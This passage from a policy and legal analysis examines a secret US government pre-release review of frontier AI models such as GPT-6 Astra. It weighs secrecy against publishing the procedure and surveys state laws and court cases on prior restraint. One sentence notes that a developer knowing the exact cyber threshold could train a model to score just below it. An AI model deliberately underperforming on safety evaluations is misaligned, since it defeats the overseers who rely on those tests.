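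GPT-6 Astra is the most informative case because it was the first model OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI itself slowed the release to add safety tests, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). On 3 September it offered Astra first to organisations in its Daybreak Access programme, and promised it to paying ChatGPT users and developers "in the coming days". It kept the most powerful cyber capabilities for a small group of trusted testers, which reportedly included the US government.

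OpenAI planned a much shorter gap between Astra's release to its first customers and its public release than Sol's thirteen days, although Astra was more dangerous. One reason may be that OpenAI had separated the riskiest capabilities from the version most people would use. It also reported that Astra resisted jailbreaks much better than Sol, including during long tasks, where UK testers had found weaknesses in Sol's safeguards. Or officials may have finished their review before 3 September. A smooth launch would look the same from outside whether the government had approved Astra early or had left the decision to OpenAI.

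The emails span Astra's launch, so some may be about it. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and the Gemini 4 models came out after the last email, so the index offers little or no evidence about how officials treated them. Each company could clear this up for its own model by publishing when the government got access, whether officials asked for a delay, and whether they removed anyone from the list of early customers. None of that would reveal how the classified tests work.

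### Arguments for secrecy and for publication

The case for secrecy is strongest for the cyber benchmark. A lab that knew the exact threshold could train a model to score just below it, and an attacker who read the tests could learn which skills the government tests for and which it misses. There is also a good reason to hide the partners' names. The partners have early access to powerful models, and publishing their names would show foreign intelligence services whom to attack to get the same access.

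Officials also need flexibility to respond to new dangers. OpenAI went from Sol to its first Critical model in ten weeks, and a federal rule that goes through public comment usually takes much longer. A voluntary arrangement lets officials and labs change the terms whenever both agree. Starks (2026), in *National cyber director*, reported that Cairncross continued to argue in October for working closely with industry and against overregulation.

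But neither argument requires a secret procedure. An exam board can publish the syllabus and marking rules while keeping the questions secret. Similarly, the government could publish who decides, how long they have, what kinds of danger count and how a company can challenge the result. If a new threat made those rules obsolete, officials could publish new ones.

Publishing the rules would help companies plan. Axios noted that developers want to know early whether a model in training will fall under the framework, because a 30-day review affects launch dates, contracts and the supply of computing power. OpenAI can ask the officials it already deals with, but a start-up that wasn't at the August meeting may not know whom to ask. Semafor reported industry fears that such firms would not volunteer for a review they knew so little about. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent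 advantage*, argued more broadly that secrecy favours the large companies that have read the rules. Officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

State legislatures have set public rules for frontier developers. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Developers must report these incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028.

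These laws don't set up a classified test of each model before release, so they are not a direct substitute for the federal framework. They do let a small company read its duties in advance, which the August framework doesn't. The administration has a good case for keeping its tests and partners secret, but it hasn't given a convincing reason for hiding the procedure.

### What a lawful approval system would need

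Only Congress could give the government the power to refuse releases, because a compulsory permit system needs a statute, as Heath noted in Just Security. When Protect Democracy asked for records of the framework's legal authority, the government cited only a draft executive order from 24 May, which included a discussion with Justice Department lawyers. A president can use an executive order to coordinate agencies and invite companies to cooperate, but needs a legal basis to compel companies. The export-control power that Commerce used against Anthropic is a doubtful basis for this.

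Courts would probably want Congress to be explicit. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide questions of great economic and political importance. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), it told judges to interpret statutes themselves rather than defer to an agency's reading. Commerce therefore could not count on a court accepting a creative interpretation of an old law.

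The First Amendment would add further requirements if courts treated a model or its answers as speech. Requiring approval before release would then be a prior restraint, a restriction on speech before it reaches the public. In the leading case, *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a system that required a state board to approve films before cinemas could show them, because a cinema had to start its own lawsuit after a refusal and had no assurance of a prompt ruling. The Court held that the censor must decide quickly and go to court to justify a ban, and that any restriction before the court's decision must be brief.

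The Court has required less of a permit system when permits don't depend on what someone wants to say. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), which concerned permits for large events in parks, it still required standards clear enough for a judge to review an official's decision. The government would argue that a limit on hacking ability likewise regulates what a model does, regardless of the views it expresses. A developer could answer that a model hacks by writing text and code, so testers have to judge what it writes.

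An appeals panel applied the stricter approach to software in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), a case about export licences for encryption source code. The panel objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion and that applicants had no adequate way to challenge them in court. *Bernstein* is not binding, because the appeals court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case and the government then relaxed its rules. Model weights are also less like ordinary speech than source code is, because programmers can read source code but nobody can read weights in the same way. Still, the panel's objections about discretion and judicial review would apply quite well to the Sol preview.

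Even if courts decided that models aren't speech, ordinary administrative law would limit an approval system. Courts can overturn arbitrary agency decisions, but usually only final ones, and an email that leaves a customer off a list might not count as final. The Freedom of Information Act also requires agencies to publish general rules and, with some exceptions, protects people from being harmed by rules that an agency should have published but didn't. One exception is for people who actually had timely notice of the rule, so the Act might protect a start-up that officials never briefed, but probably not OpenAI.

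The administration can answer that none of this applies to a voluntary scheme, which is true if companies can really refuse. But in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court considered the pressure on book distributors as well as a state commission's formal powers. It ruled against the commission, which could not ban books and only sent distributors notices about titles it disliked, reminding them that it could recommend prosecution. If models count as speech, a company that could prove officials had threatened it with export controls might have a similar claim, though nobody has shown that they threatened OpenAI.

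A lawful system could still keep its tests secret. Congress would name the agency and the dangers it may act on. The agency would publish a general standard, decide within a fixed period and give the developer written reasons for any refusal. The developer could then go to a judge, who would read the classified evidence in private, as judges already do in some disputes over government records. The FRONTIER Act would create parts of this system for emergency restrictions.

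OpenAI would have had much less to complain about in June under a system like that, because it would have known the standard and the deadline. It would still have objected to the agency's power to refuse.
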